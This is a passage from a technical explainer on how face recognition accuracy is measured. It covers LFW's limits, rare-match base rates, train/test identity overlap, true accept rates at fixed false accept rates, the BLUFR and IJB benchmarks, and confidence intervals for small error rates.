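This also means that 82.81% is no more a natural measure of accuracy than 99.79% is. Wu and colleagues used a face recognition network to find difficult pairs, and adjusted the selection until the test was neither too easy nor too hard. Their first version of ND-Twins used the most difficult pairs they could find, but no network did better than guessing, so they relaxed the selection. Researchers can use the scores to compare networks on a particular weakness, but not to estimate how often a system would fail on ordinary photographs.

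### When matches are rare

Half of LFW's pairs show the same person, but in most searches nearly every comparison is between different people. At the same error rates, a declared match is therefore less likely to be correct in a search than on LFW.

With its threshold at 3, the example system has a TAR of 99.865% and a FAR of 0.135%. If it makes 10 million comparisons and one in 10,000 is mated, it accepts about 999 of the 1,000 mated pairs and about 13,500 of the 9,999,000 non-mated pairs. Only 999 of the roughly 14,500 declared matches, or 7%, are correct.

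In general, if a share π of all comparisons are mated, the share of declared matches that are correct is:

correct share = π × TAR / [π × TAR + (1 − π) × FAR]

| Share of comparisons that are mated | Declared matches that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as on LFW | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07% |

The system and its two error rates are the same in every row. Learned-Miller and colleagues give a similar example of an office building with 901 enrolled people and a system that is 99% accurate. When one of those people arrives, the system compares the new image with one correct entry and 900 wrong ones. At a false accept rate of 1%, about nine of the wrong entries would also count as matches.

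Plain accuracy hides the problem when mated pairs are rare. If only one pair in 10,000 were mated, a program that always answered "different people" would be 99.99% accurate but would never find anyone. The example system would score lower, at 99.865%.

Raising the threshold helps. For the example system's two bell curves, a score s is exp(6s − 18) times as likely to come from a mated pair as from a non-mated one, if both kinds are equally common. When they aren't, the most accurate threshold is the score at which this ratio exactly offsets the rarity of mated pairs:

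t = 3 + ln[(1 − π) / π] / 6

With equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, this gives a threshold of 3, which LFW's procedure would also find. With one mated pair in 10,000, it gives about 4.5. At 4.5, about 96% of declared matches are correct, but the system rejects 6.7% of mated pairs, compared with 0.135% at 3.

An LFW score doesn't indicate how large that loss will be for a real system, because the procedure never uses such a strict threshold. In 2011, for example, Face.com's system led the field with 91.3% accuracy, but with a threshold strict enough to reject every non-mated pair in the test, it accepted only a little over 55% of the mated pairs. Taigman and Wolf presented that acceptance rate as a major advance because it was almost double the best earlier result.

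### People in both the training and the test data

Researchers who train on millions of web photographs can easily and unknowingly break LFW's rule against training on people in the test set, because many of the people in LFW are famous.

In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between LFW and MS1MV2, a popular training set of 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. For each face in LFW's test pairs, they used a network to find the two most similar images in MS1MV2, and human annotators then judged all 24,000 candidate matches. They found that 2,009 of LFW's test people, or 46.93%, were also in MS1MV2, and that 384 LFW images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

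To see whether this overlap raised scores, they trained six recognition methods on two versions of MS1MV2. One version left out everyone they had found in LFW, while the other kept those people and left out an equal number of randomly chosen folders, each meant to hold one person's images. The table gives the accuracy with the overlap minus the accuracy without it, in percentage points. MLFW consists of CALFW's images with artificial masks added, and TALFW consists of LFW's images with added noise designed to mislead recognition networks.

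| Test set | Average difference | Range over the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.00 | −0.08 to +0.05 |
| CALFW | +0.07 | −0.05 to +0.21 |
| CPLFW | +0.14 | +0.01 to +0.32 |
| MLFW | +0.63 | +0.15 to +1.01 |
| TALFW | +1.02 | +0.34 to +1.95 |

(The averages printed in the paper repeat the results of one method, CosFace. Those above use all six.)

Having seen the people before does not improve a network's LFW score, and methods differ by only a few pairs either way. Networks get almost every pair right even for people they have never seen, so there is little room for improvement. Familiarity has a larger effect on the harder sets, where networks make more errors.

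However, MS1MV2 sometimes splits one person's images across several folders (Arnold Schwarzenegger has at least three), so a network trained on it learns to treat those folders as different people. The results above come from a version in which Wu and colleagues had merged the split folders they found. When they left the folders split, overlap gave no average advantage on LFW, CALFW and CPLFW. Overlap may therefore have contributed very little to the scores on those three sets of networks trained on the original MS1MV2.

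Dai and colleagues found a far larger effect by measuring errors at strict thresholds. They took a network trained on WebFace42M, a dataset of about 2 million people, and tested it on MS1MV3, a relative of MS1MV2. Their automated check flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M. They then removed those people, along with duplicate entries, and tested the same network again.

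| False match rate | Mated pairs missed, everyone included | Mated pairs missed, flagged people removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 |

Much of the increase at the strictest setting comes from the threshold. Training pushes the people in the training set apart, so even the most similar strangers among them get fairly low scores. The few highest non-mated scores determine the threshold for a false match rate of one in a million. That threshold rose from 0.339 to 0.527 when the flagged people were removed, and the higher threshold rejects many more mated pairs.

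The study helps explain why training a network on people who appear in the test has little visible effect on LFW results. For 99.9% of non-mated pairs (images of two different people), the distribution of scores was almost the same whether or not the network had trained on those people. The two distributions separated clearly only among the highest 1 in 10,000 scores, and LFW has only 3,000 non-mated pairs.

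The ratios may overstate the effect of overlap. Removing the same number of people at random left the error rate unchanged, so the smaller test set isn't the cause. But people who are missing from WebFace42M may also have worse photographs or more labelling errors, and random removal can't rule that out. Dai and colleagues describe their result as a bias in reported scores, not as the causal effect of training on the test people. Their check found no sign of overlap with LFW. The makers of WebFace42M had tried to remove LFW's people, and the share of them that the check still flagged was no higher than its false alarm rate.

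### Ranking networks without real faces

Computer-generated faces could avoid accidental overlap with real celebrities and the need to collect photographs without consent. In a 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues still considered synthetic test sets less reliable than real ones. Their 2026 study tested this with 24 networks, 12 synthetic datasets and seven real ones.

A synthetic test is useful for comparing networks if it puts them in the same order as a real test. Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation:

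ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of networks and dᵢ is the difference between network i's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Two synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, did best, and their correlation with the real sets averaged 0.87 across four error measures. With 24 networks, a correlation of 0.87 means that a network's rank typically differs by three or four places. When the researchers ranked the networks by accuracy, the two sets agreed with the real ones only slightly less than the real ones agreed with each other. The two datasets designed for testing did worst. SynMulti-PIE averaged 0.03, and ControlFace10k averaged −0.52, so it tended to rank better networks lower. ControlFace10k's faces are too alike, which gives many non-mated pairs high scores.

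MorphFace and Vec2Face rank networks in much the same order as LFW, but the scores themselves differ. A network's accuracy differed from its LFW accuracy by an average of 4.5 points on MorphFace and 3.8 points on Vec2Face. Those gaps are many times larger than the differences between leading networks on LFW.

The 24 networks were probably easier to rank than 15 networks that all score about 99.8%, because they ranged from small or older networks to strong recent ones, and seven were trained only on synthetic faces. Some of those seven were trained on faces from generators that supplied test sets, such as IDiff-Face and HyperFace, so synthetic tests need their own checks for overlap with the training data.

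### What LFW is still good for

LFW remains a convenient check that a system works at all. Its test pairs use only 7,701 different images, the code is widely available, and there are nearly two decades of published results to compare with. Before relying on a network they had downloaded, Dai and colleagues confirmed that it reproduced its published LFW score of 99.82%. A score of 98% would have been good reason to look for a damaged file or a mistake in how they cropped the faces.

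LFW is mainly useful for detecting faults. A modern network that scores 98% on it probably has something wrong with it, but a score of 99.8% does little to predict how well a network will handle twins, bad lighting or a search in which matches are rare.

The curators, Huang and colleagues, say much the same on their website, where they warn that no LFW result, however good, shows that an algorithm is "suitable for any commercial purpose". They say that verification results are a poor guide to performance in searches. They also note that LFW has no babies, very few children or people over 80, relatively few women, and few or no members of many ethnic groups. Covered faces and low-resolution images are uncommon too. The dataset is too small to support firm conclusions about any one group, and the curators published it to help researchers make progress on verification, not to vet products before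 deployment.

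## True accept rate at a fixed false accept rate

Under LFW's rules, the false accept rate (FAR) is whatever results from the most accurate threshold. In most later verification benchmarks, researchers choose the FAR first, find the threshold that produces it, and report the true accept rate (TAR) at that threshold. Papers write the result in forms such as "TAR@FAR=0.1%". Some tables give the FAR as a fraction and others as a percentage, so "0.01" can mean one false accept in 100 or one in 10,000.

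### Finding the threshold

The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the similarity score of every non-mated pair in the test. Call the number of these pairs M.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply M by the permitted FAR and round down. The result, k, is the number of false accepts allowed.
4. Place the threshold just above the score in position k + 1, so that only the top k scores reach it.
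5. Count the mated pairs that reach the threshold, and divide by the number of mated pairs.

With 10,000 non-mated pairs and a FAR of 0.1%, k is 10, and the threshold goes between the 10th and 11th highest scores. The other 9,989 scores don't affect it as long as they stay below the 11th.

Tied scores complicate step 4. Suppose a system rounds its scores to two decimals, and the 10th, 11th and 12th highest non-mated scores are all 0.52. A threshold of 0.52 accepts all three, for a FAR of 0.12%, while a threshold just above 0.52 accepts none, for a FAR of 0.09%, so no threshold gives exactly 0.10%. The steps above use the stricter threshold, which keeps the FAR within its limit.

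Some researchers interpolate instead. If the TAR is 91.0% at a FAR of 0.09% and 91.9% at 0.12%, a straight line between the two points gives 91.3% at 0.10%. No single threshold achieves that result, although a system could match it on average by using the looser threshold for a random third of its comparisons. The choice of method can matter when k is very small, but it hardly matters with millions of non-mated pairs and finely graded scores.

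For the example system, both rates can be calculated without test data. FAR = 1 − Φ(t) and TAR = Φ(6 − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

| Permitted FAR | Threshold | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 99.82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 98.87% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 95.86% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 89.37% |

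Each tenfold cut in the FAR lowers the TAR by more than the one before, from 0.17 percentage points for the first cut to 6.5 for the last. The same system would score 99.865% on a correctly labelled LFW, but it rejects more than a tenth of mated pairs when the FAR is one in a million.

### What determines the permitted rate

The right FAR depends on how much each error costs and how often each kind of attempt occurs. Suppose a share π of attempts come from the right person, each false rejection costs R, and each false accept costs A. The average cost of an attempt is then:

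cost = π × (1 − TAR) × R + (1 − π) × FAR × A

For the example system, the cheapest threshold is:

t = 3 + ln[(1 − π)A / (πR)] / 6

If the two errors cost the same, this reduces to the formula for the most accurate threshold in the previous section.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 to unlock a phone comes from a stranger. If letting a stranger in is 1,000 times as bad as making the owner try again, the greater harm offsets the rarity of strangers, and the best threshold is 3. If it is 100,000 times as bad, the best threshold is 3.77. At that threshold, the FAR is about 1 in 12,000, and the system rejects 1.3% of the owner's attempts.

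Few organisations can reliably estimate these costs, so many rely on a standard. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better when people log in with a biometric such as a face. The limit applies to strangers who make no effort to resemble the account holder, and a system must meet it for every demographic group with one fixed threshold. The guidelines also recommend, but don't require, a false non-match rate below 5%. The earlier limit on false matches was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, which attributes the change to better technology and closer alignment with other standards, such as the certification programme of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group.

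NIST favours a low false match rate because a rejected user can try again or log in another way. At a FAR of 1 in 10,000, the example system rejects 1.13% of mated pairs. If a second attempt were independent of the first, 0.013% of users would fail both.

Retries help impostors too, so the guidelines limit them. A face system with adequate protection against photographs and masks may allow ten failed attempts in a row before it imposes a delay, and 100 in total. If attempts were independent, a stranger with 100 of them would succeed about 1% of the time at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 per attempt. But they are far from independent, because each one compares the same two faces. A stranger who looks nothing like the owner will probably keep failing, while a close lookalike may get in at once.

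A low false match rate also does not protect against someone who deliberately impersonates the owner. Partly for this reason, NIST allows a biometric only together with a physical device the user holds.

The example system would meet both figures at 1 in 10,000 and at 1 in 100,000, but not at 1 in a million, where it rejects over 10% of mated pairs. Leading real systems do better on good photographs. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) cites a NIST result in which the best system rejected only 0.07% of mated visa comparisons at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. For images from border kiosks, where people don't pose as carefully, the best system rejected 3.38% at 1 in 100,000.

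### BLUFR: every possible pair in LFW

LFW's standard list is too short for such strict limits. With 3,000 non-mated pairs, a FAR of 0.1% permits only three false accepts. Liao also argued in *Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition* that a standard LFW accuracy of 97% may be too optimistic, because the corresponding FAR could be as high as 3%.

In 2014, Liao and three co-authors published an alternative called BLUFR, which uses all 13,233 LFW images. It consists of ten trials, each with its own training and test sets. *Face Search at Scale* (Wang, Otto and Jain, 2015) gives the average test set as 9,708 images of 4,249 people. Comparing every test image with every other produces an average of 156,915 mated and 46,960,863 non-mated scores per trial. A FAR of 0.1% permits nearly 47,000 false accepts instead of three. BLUFR also includes a search test, which a later section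 covers.

The published figure is the mean TAR over the ten trials minus the standard deviation, so a system scores lower if its results vary more. But each trial's test set contains about three-quarters of the people in LFW, so any two share at least 2,700 people. The standard deviation therefore understates how much the TAR would vary with entirely new people.

Using every pair also gives far more weight to people with many photographs. LFW has 530 photographs of George W. Bush, which form 140,185 of the dataset's 242,257 mated pairs, or more than half. In any trial with Bush in the test set, the TAR depends largely on how well the system recognises him. The standard list has only 300 mated pairs per fold, so no one can dominate it to that extent.

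Wang, Otto and Jain tested a commercial matcher that scored 90.35% under the standard protocol but had a TAR of only 58.56% at a FAR of 0.1% under BLUFR. They also tested their own networks under both protocols, as Yi, Lei and colleagues had already done with theirs in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), which introduced the CASIA-WebFace training set.

The last column of the table shows how large a drop to expect from the change of measure alone. It assumes two bell curves of equal width for each system, as in the example system, spaced far enough apart to produce that system's standard accuracy. The formula is TAR = Φ(2Φ⁻¹(accuracy) − 3.09), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

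| System | Standard LFW accuracy | TAR at FAR 0.1% under BLUFR | TAR expected from the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 90.35% | 58.56% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues, one network | 96.95% | 83.39% | 74% |
| Wang and colleagues, seven networks | 97.52% | 87.65% | 80% |
| Yi and colleagues, one network | 97.73% | 80.26% | 82% |

The commercial matcher fell by 32 points, while a system with bell-shaped scores and the same accuracy would have fallen by 59. This estimate is rough, because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly and BLUFR weights people differently, but it suggests that the stricter FAR can account for the whole fall. The ranking in the table also changes under BLUFR. The network that Yi and colleagues trained has the highest standard accuracy of the four entries, but a lower TAR under BLUFR than either of the other networks.

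TAR also depends on the kind of photograph. The commercial matcher was among the best in NIST's 2014 tests, and its makers designed it for pictures like mugshots. When Wang and colleagues tested it on police mugshots, with about 340,000 mated and over 4 billion non-mated pairs, its TAR was 99.3% at the same FAR of 0.1%. Their own network reached 97.7%, even after they retrained it on mugshots.

Recent networks score close to the maximum on this test too. Sony and colleagues compared all 87.5 million possible pairs of LFW images in a single run. AdaFace, a freely available network, accepted 99.09% of mated pairs at a FAR of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the FAR used in BLUFR. The faces were tightly cropped, which is the input AdaFace is designed for. With the full 250 × 250 images, background included, its TAR fell to 77.31%. The TAR of ArcFace, an older network, fell from 98.86% to 32.88%.

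### The IJB benchmarks: comparing templates

BLUFR has more comparisons than the standard protocol, but it uses the same photographs, few of which show a face from the side. The IARPA Janus Benchmarks (IJB) use harder images. Janus was a face recognition programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* (Klare, Klein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first benchmark, IJB-A, with 5,712 images and 2,085 videos of 500 people. Crowdworkers, rather than a detector, marked the faces, so the dataset includes full profiles and faces that software often fails to find.

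IJB also differs from LFW in comparing templates, each built from one or more images or video frames of a person, rather than single photographs. Klare and colleagues wanted to reflect cases such as a watch list, where the police may have several photographs of a suspect. Wang and colleagues found that IJB-A's templates contain between one and 202 images.

IJB-A has ten random splits, each with 333 people for training and 167 for testing. In each split, some of a test person's images and videos form a single gallery template. The rest form several probe templates: one for each image or video, one that combines them all, and, where there is enough material, two more that divide them at random. Each probe template has one mated comparison, which is with the same person's gallery template.

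Klare and colleagues specified 10,000 non-mated comparisons per split and made them harder than random ones by requiring both people to be of the same gender and their skin colour to differ by no more than one step on a six-step scale. This removes some of the easy clues in LFW's random pairs. They asked for the TAR at FARs of 1% and 0.1%. A government-owned system, which they described as competitive with the best published ones, scored 40.6% and 19.8%, respectively.

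IJB-A's stricter setting permits only about ten false accepts per split, too few to test lower rates. Its successor, IJB-B, therefore has far more comparisons, as Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues explain in *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset*. NIST's *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* (2017) gives the figures for IJB-C, the third and largest benchmark in the series.

| Benchmark | People | Mated comparisons | Non-mated comparisons | False accepts permitted at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in a million |
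|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A (average split) | 167 | 1,756 | 9,992 | 0 | 0 |
| IJB-B | 1,845 | 10,270 | 8,000,000 | 800 | 8 |
| IJB-C | 3,531 | 19,557 | 15,638,932 | 1,563 | 15 |

IJB-B and IJB-C each have one fixed list of comparisons instead of ten splits. In IJB-B, half of a person's photographs go into the gallery template. The remaining photographs and all the video frames go into probe templates in several combinations, such as one video, all the videos, or everything together. A photograph can appear in up to three probe templates and a video frame in up to four. The 10,270 mated comparisons therefore contain much less independent information than 10,270 separate pairs of photographs would.

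### How systems combine several images

The IJB rules let developers decide how to combine images into a template. Wang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every image in one template and every image in the other, then averaged the results. They left out images in which their software couldn't locate the facial features, unless the template had no others. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler method, averaging each template's embeddings before comparing them.

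The two methods are closely related. For embeddings of length 1, the average of all the pairwise cosines equals the dot product of the two average vectors, ā · b̄. A system that averages the embeddings first and then takes a cosine computes:

(ā · b̄) / (‖ā‖ ‖b̄‖)

The average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, so dividing by its length raises a positive score. Suppose a template has two images with toy embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the probe is a single image at (0.8, 0.6). The images' cosines with the probe are 0.80 and 0.96, which average 0.88. The average embedding is (0.8, 0.4), and its cosine with the probe is 0.98. This is higher than either image's cosine because the two embeddings lie on opposite sides of the probe and their differences from it largely cancel out.

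Such cancellation can greatly raise a TAR. If the example system averaged two independent scores for every comparison, both of its bell curves would narrow by a factor of √2, and its TAR at a FAR of one in a million would rise from 89% to 99.99%. Real gains are smaller because neighbouring video frames tend to share the same blur, lighting and pose. Still, IJB results come from comparing templates, and the same network would probably reject more mated pairs if it had only one photograph on each side.

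### Rankings that change with the false accept rate

Sony and colleagues tested ArcFace and AdaFace on both of the larger benchmarks. The versions they tested were trained on about 4 million images for ArcFace and about 12 million for AdaFace.

| Benchmark and FAR | ArcFace TAR | AdaFace TAR |
|---|---|---|
| IJB-B, 1 in 10,000 | 93.91% | 94.41% |
| IJB-B, 1 in 100,000 | 89.01% | 87.50% |
| IJB-B, 1 in a million | 81.27% | 72.64% |
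| IJB-C, 1 in 10,000 | 95.06% | 95.38% |
| IJB-C, 1 in 100,000 | 90.58% | 88.61% |
| IJB-C, 1 in a million | 83.05% | 73.17% |

At a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 on IJB-C, AdaFace accepts only about 60 more of the 19,557 mated comparisons than ArcFace. At a rate of one in a million, ArcFace accepts more than 1,900 more than AdaFace.

This can happen because a TAR describes a single point on the ROC curve, and two curves can cross. A second system could have the same non-mated scores as the example system, but mated scores that average 8.28 with a standard deviation of 2. Both systems would accept 98.9% of mated pairs at a FAR of 1 in 10,000. The second system would accept slightly fewer at 1 in 1,000 (99.5% against 99.8%), but many more at 1 in a million (96% against 89%). Its mated scores are higher on average but more spread out, so more of them are very low and more also clear a strict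 threshold.

The choice of FAR also affects how useful an improvement seems. Sony and colleagues combined AdaFace's scores with those of BLIP-2, a general-purpose image and text model not trained specifically for face recognition. On IJB-C, this raised the TAR by 1.4 points at a FAR of 1 in 10,000 and by 12.6 points, to 85.81%, at a FAR of 1 in a million.

ArcFace's lead at one in a million is less secure than its size suggests, because the threshold depends on only the 15 or so highest non-mated scores on IJB-C and the eight highest on IJB-B. The two benchmarks share many people, so their results aren't independent. On another test, with about 1.25 billion non-mated pairs of single photographs in each of five parts, AdaFace led at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The reversal may therefore be particular to the IJB images and templates.

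Because so few scores determine the threshold, a handful of wrong labels could move it. The notes NIST published with IJB-C list many corrections, including one for Queen Máxima of the Netherlands, who had been in the data as two different people. If the curators had missed this, any comparison between her two entries would have counted as non-mated, and a good network would have given it a very high score. A few such errors could use up most of the 15 permitted false accepts and raise the threshold, lowering TAR most for the networks that best recognised the mislabelled people.

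### Thresholds from the test and thresholds set in advance

These benchmarks, like NIST's verification test, usually set the threshold using the test's own non-mated scores. This is a problem even with perfect labels, because nobody has those scores when installing a real system.

Suppose the operator of the example system sets the threshold at 3.72, for a FAR of 1 in 10,000. At the new site, perhaps because the cameras are poorer, every non-mated score is 0.5 higher, while mated scores stay the same. With the threshold unchanged, the FAR rises to about 6.4 in 10,000 and the TAR stays at 98.9%. A benchmark run on data from the same site would use a threshold of 4.22 to keep the FAR at 1 in 10,000, and would report a TAR of 96.3%. The benchmark would show a modest loss of TAR, but the operator's actual problem is that false accepts have increased more than sixfold.

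Dai and colleagues found a similar shift in the network they tested for training overlap. Once they removed the people it had trained on, it needed a much higher threshold for the same false match rate. An operator who used the threshold from the full test would have exceeded the intended false match rate on people new to the network.

De Freitas Pereira and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the people in a dataset into two groups. They set the threshold on the first group, at a false match rate of 0.1%, and apply it unchanged to the second. They report both error rates for the second group, since either may differ from the first group's. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had set the threshold at the equal error rate. They switched because security applications need few false matches.

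They tested four neural networks and an older, hand-designed method. The networks' false match rates on new people mostly stayed close to 0.1%, but the older method's rate rose well above the target on video frames from phones and laptops. If they had set the threshold on the second group, the false match rate would have been 0.1% by construction, hiding the rise.

They also used one threshold for all conditions. In a test of head pose, their best network rejected no mated pairs at 45 degrees but about 35% in full profile. The error rates dropped sharply when they repeated the test with a separate threshold for each pose, and dropped further when they chose those thresholds on the second group. Benchmarks that report frontal and profile results separately often allow this adjustment implicitly, because each part gets its own threshold. A real system generally uses the same threshold for every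 face.

Setting the threshold on separate people still doesn't reproduce a real installation. Both groups came from the same collection, with the same cameras and procedures, so the networks' steady false match rates don't show that a threshold would give similar rates at a different site. The method also makes systems harder to rank, since a system may reject fewer mated pairs only because its false match rate exceeded the target. TAR at a fixed FAR avoids this problem and remains more convenient for comparing networks.

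Dividing the people also leaves fewer comparisons for each step. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues split four datasets this way, into groups of 42 to 65 people. IJB-C has no such division, so for that benchmark they too reported a curve calculated entirely from the test scores.

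## How many comparisons a low error rate requires

If LFW's curators had drawn a different 6,000 pairs from similar photographs, every network's score would have come out slightly different. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. For a measured accuracy p on n independent pairs, the simplest 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p) / n]

The 95% describes the method. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the true accuracy.

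A network with 12 errors on LFW scores 99.80%, with an interval of ± 0.11 points, or about seven pairs either way. All 15 networks that Wu and colleagues tested scored within that interval, so the scores alone can't rank them reliably.

The simple formula becomes unreliable when errors are rare, partly because it's symmetrical and can extend below an error rate of zero. The Wilson interval, a common replacement, uses z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

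[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For the same 12 errors it runs from 99.65% to 99.89%.

Both formulas assume independent pairs, which is roughly true of LFW's non-mated pairs. An average fold has about 575 people and 300 non-mated pairs, each with two people, so each person appears about once. FaceNet's standard error across folds, 0.09 points, is also close to the 0.08 the simple formula gives for 22 errors.

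The separate error rates are less certain, because each is estimated from only half of the pairs. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) calculates the uncertainty of published error rates as a percentage of each rate. For an error rate of 0.37% on 3,000 LFW pairs, the 95% uncertainty is 54% of the rate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17% to 0.57%. For an error rate of 0.20%, the uncertainty is 67% of the rate.

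### Two networks on the same pairs

Two networks tested on the same pairs can be easier to tell apart than they would seem from their separate confidence intervals. Suppose network A makes 12 errors on LFW and network B makes 18, for scores of 99.80% and 99.70%.

If B's errors include all 12 of A's, the networks disagree on only six pairs, and A is right on all six. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour B as A. The chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so this result is fairly good evidence that A is better.

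If the networks share no errors, they disagree on 30 pairs, and A is right on 18 of them. Two equally accurate networks would produce a split at least this uneven 36% of the time. The networks' scores are the same in both cases, but only the first case gives much reason to prefer A.

This paired comparison (McNemar's test) uses only the pairs that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. It therefore helps most when the networks make many of the same mistakes. On LFW, these shared mistakes are likely to include the seven mislabelled pairs.

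The paired test finds a difference between A and B when they share errors, even though their standard errors overlap (99.80% ± 0.06 and 99.70% ± 0.07). This also shows a limit to the advice of Huang and colleagues that overlapping standard errors mean no significant difference. Readers can rarely run the test themselves, because it requires a list of the pairs each network got wrong. Its results also need caution when there are many networks. Fifteen networks form 105 comparisons, and about five would pass a 5% test by luck even if all the networks were equally good.

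### The rule of three and the rule of 30

Measuring a strict false accept rate (FAR) requires far more comparisons than LFW has. LFW has 3,000 non-mated pairs, so a FAR of 0.01% corresponds to 0.3 expected false accepts. *Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (Marshalkin, 2026) treats such a measurement as unreliable and uses a FAR of 1% for its main results, although the standards relevant to its argument set limits of 0.05% or lower.

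A test with no errors at all still leaves room for a true error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / n

A network with no false accepts on LFW's 3,000 non-mated pairs could therefore still have a FAR of 0.1%, ten times NIST's limit for logging in. Showing that the FAR is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 independent comparisons without an error. The FIDO Alliance's certification uses a lower confidence level. According to Marshalkin, the certification applies its limits to the upper end of an 80% confidence bound, so showing the same FAR would take about 16,000 error-free comparisons.

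The rule of 30 applies to tests that do produce errors. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, credit it to George Doddington. With at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. For example, 30 errors in 3,000 trials give a measured rate of 1%, so the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

The number 30 comes from how random counts vary. A count of k rare, independent errors has a standard deviation of about √k, so its relative uncertainty is about 1/√k. At 90% confidence, the margin for 30 errors is 1.645/√30, or ±30%. Narrowing it to ±10% takes about 260 errors. Fallahi and colleagues ask for 95% confidence, which raises that number to about 370.

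| FAR | Comparisons needed if none is a false accept | Comparisons for 30 expected false accepts | Comparisons for 370 expected false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3.7 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million | 370 million |

LFW just meets the rule of 30 at a FAR of 1%. IJB-C meets it at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in a million, because that rate allows only 15 false accepts.

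Thirty errors are enough for a usable estimate, but to show that a system meets a limit, its measured error rate must be below that limit by some margin. *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an ISO/IEC international standard, calculates that 41/n is the lowest error rate that 30 errors in n independent comparisons can support at 95% confidence. A vendor with 30 false accepts would need 410,000 comparisons, rather than 300,000, to support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000.

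Another option is to model the highest scores instead of collecting more of them. *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models*, a newer international standard, fits extreme-value distributions to the top scores and extrapolates beyond the data. The estimate then depends on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape there, which a few lookalikes or wrong labels could make false.

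### No false accepts among 4,069 strangers

Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, report a 0% false accept rate for the face recognition part of a surveillance system. They enrolled the 96 people in LFW with at least 15 photographs, then searched for the 4,069 people with only one photograph. None of these 4,069 people was enrolled, and the system rejected them all.

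By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is 3/4,069, or about 0.07% of searches, so a camera that films 10,000 strangers could still falsely identify about seven of them. Dumitru and Spînu's table also lists 0% for an earlier experiment, but that one had only 20 strangers and an upper limit of about 14%, which makes it much weaker evidence.

The system made no false accepts at any threshold they tried, including looser ones, so it matters little that they checked the choice of threshold on the same test, which would normally be a concern.

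The 0.07% limit applies to searches against those 96 people. With 10,000 people enrolled, each search would involve about 100 times as many comparisons, so the same results would be consistent with false accepts in up to roughly 7% of searches. The limit also applies only to photographs like LFW's. Dumitru and Spînu left out images in which the detector did not find exactly one face, and news photographs are generally clearer than surveillance video. The experiment does show that the system rarely mistakes a random stranger in a news photograph for one of a small group.

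### Why billions of pairs may carry little information

The two rules assume independent comparisons. ISO/IEC notes that n people supply only n/2 non-mated pairs in which nobody appears twice. Three million such pairs would take 6 million people, so testers compare everyone with everyone else instead. The extra pairs reduce uncertainty, but by less than the same number of independent pairs would.

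People differ in how often a system gets them wrong. Biometrics researchers call people whom a system often fails to recognise "goats", people whose templates attract many false matches "lambs", and people who often match someone else's template "wolves". If a test happens to include an unusual number of wolves, its measured false match rate tends to be too high, and more comparisons involving the same people won't correct it.

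MegaFace, for example, forms billions of non-mated pairs by comparing photographs of just 80 people with up to a million distractors. Suppose such a test has 4 billion non-mated pairs and 4,000 false accepts, for a FAR of one in a million. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±3% of that rate. But if the 80 people's individual rates have a standard deviation as large as their mean, the average has a relative standard error of 1/√80, or 11%, and the interval widens to about ±22%.

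The 4 billion pairs give the same precision as about 80 million independent comparisons, a fiftieth as many. Adding new people would narrow the interval, but adding distractors or more photographs of the same 80 people would barely change it.

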